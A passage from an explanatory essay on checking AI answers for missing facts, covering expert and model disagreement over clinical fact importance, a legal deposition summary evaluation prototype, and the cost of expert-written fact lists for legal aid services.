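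Experts and models can also disagree about how important a fact is. In the study of clinical notes, two models that graded the same details agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). Two other models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66, but they graded different details. A physician on the research team regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline and called only one critical at first, then six after reviewing the context. The physician considered all ten clinically material, so the disagreement was about the threshold for a flag.

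Another option is to let the professional who uses the text decide which facts matter. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) describe their prototype, which lists the facts in a witness's testimony and marks each as present, partly present or missing in a summary. They plan to let lawyers add facts and mark the vital ones. That makes sense for a lawyer who knows the case, but someone asking about their own appeal can't mark the agency exception as vital if they have never heard of it.

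Experts therefore have to write, or at least approve, the lists for high-risk questions in public advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes per prompt for a first draft, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult ones. If every prompt needed legal review, a set of 250 would take about 125 to 250 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $25,000 to $50,000, excluding updates when the law changes. A national service can afford this, but it is a lot for a small charity.

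An operator can reduce the work by writing one list per rule instead of one per question. For Rule 4, the list would include who the parties are, when the court entered judgment, and whether anyone filed a motion that restarts the period. The same list would work for any question about a federal civil appeal. A charity that can't write lists for all its subjects could start with deadlines, income limits and eligibility, where someone can lose their case or benefit because an answer left out one condition.
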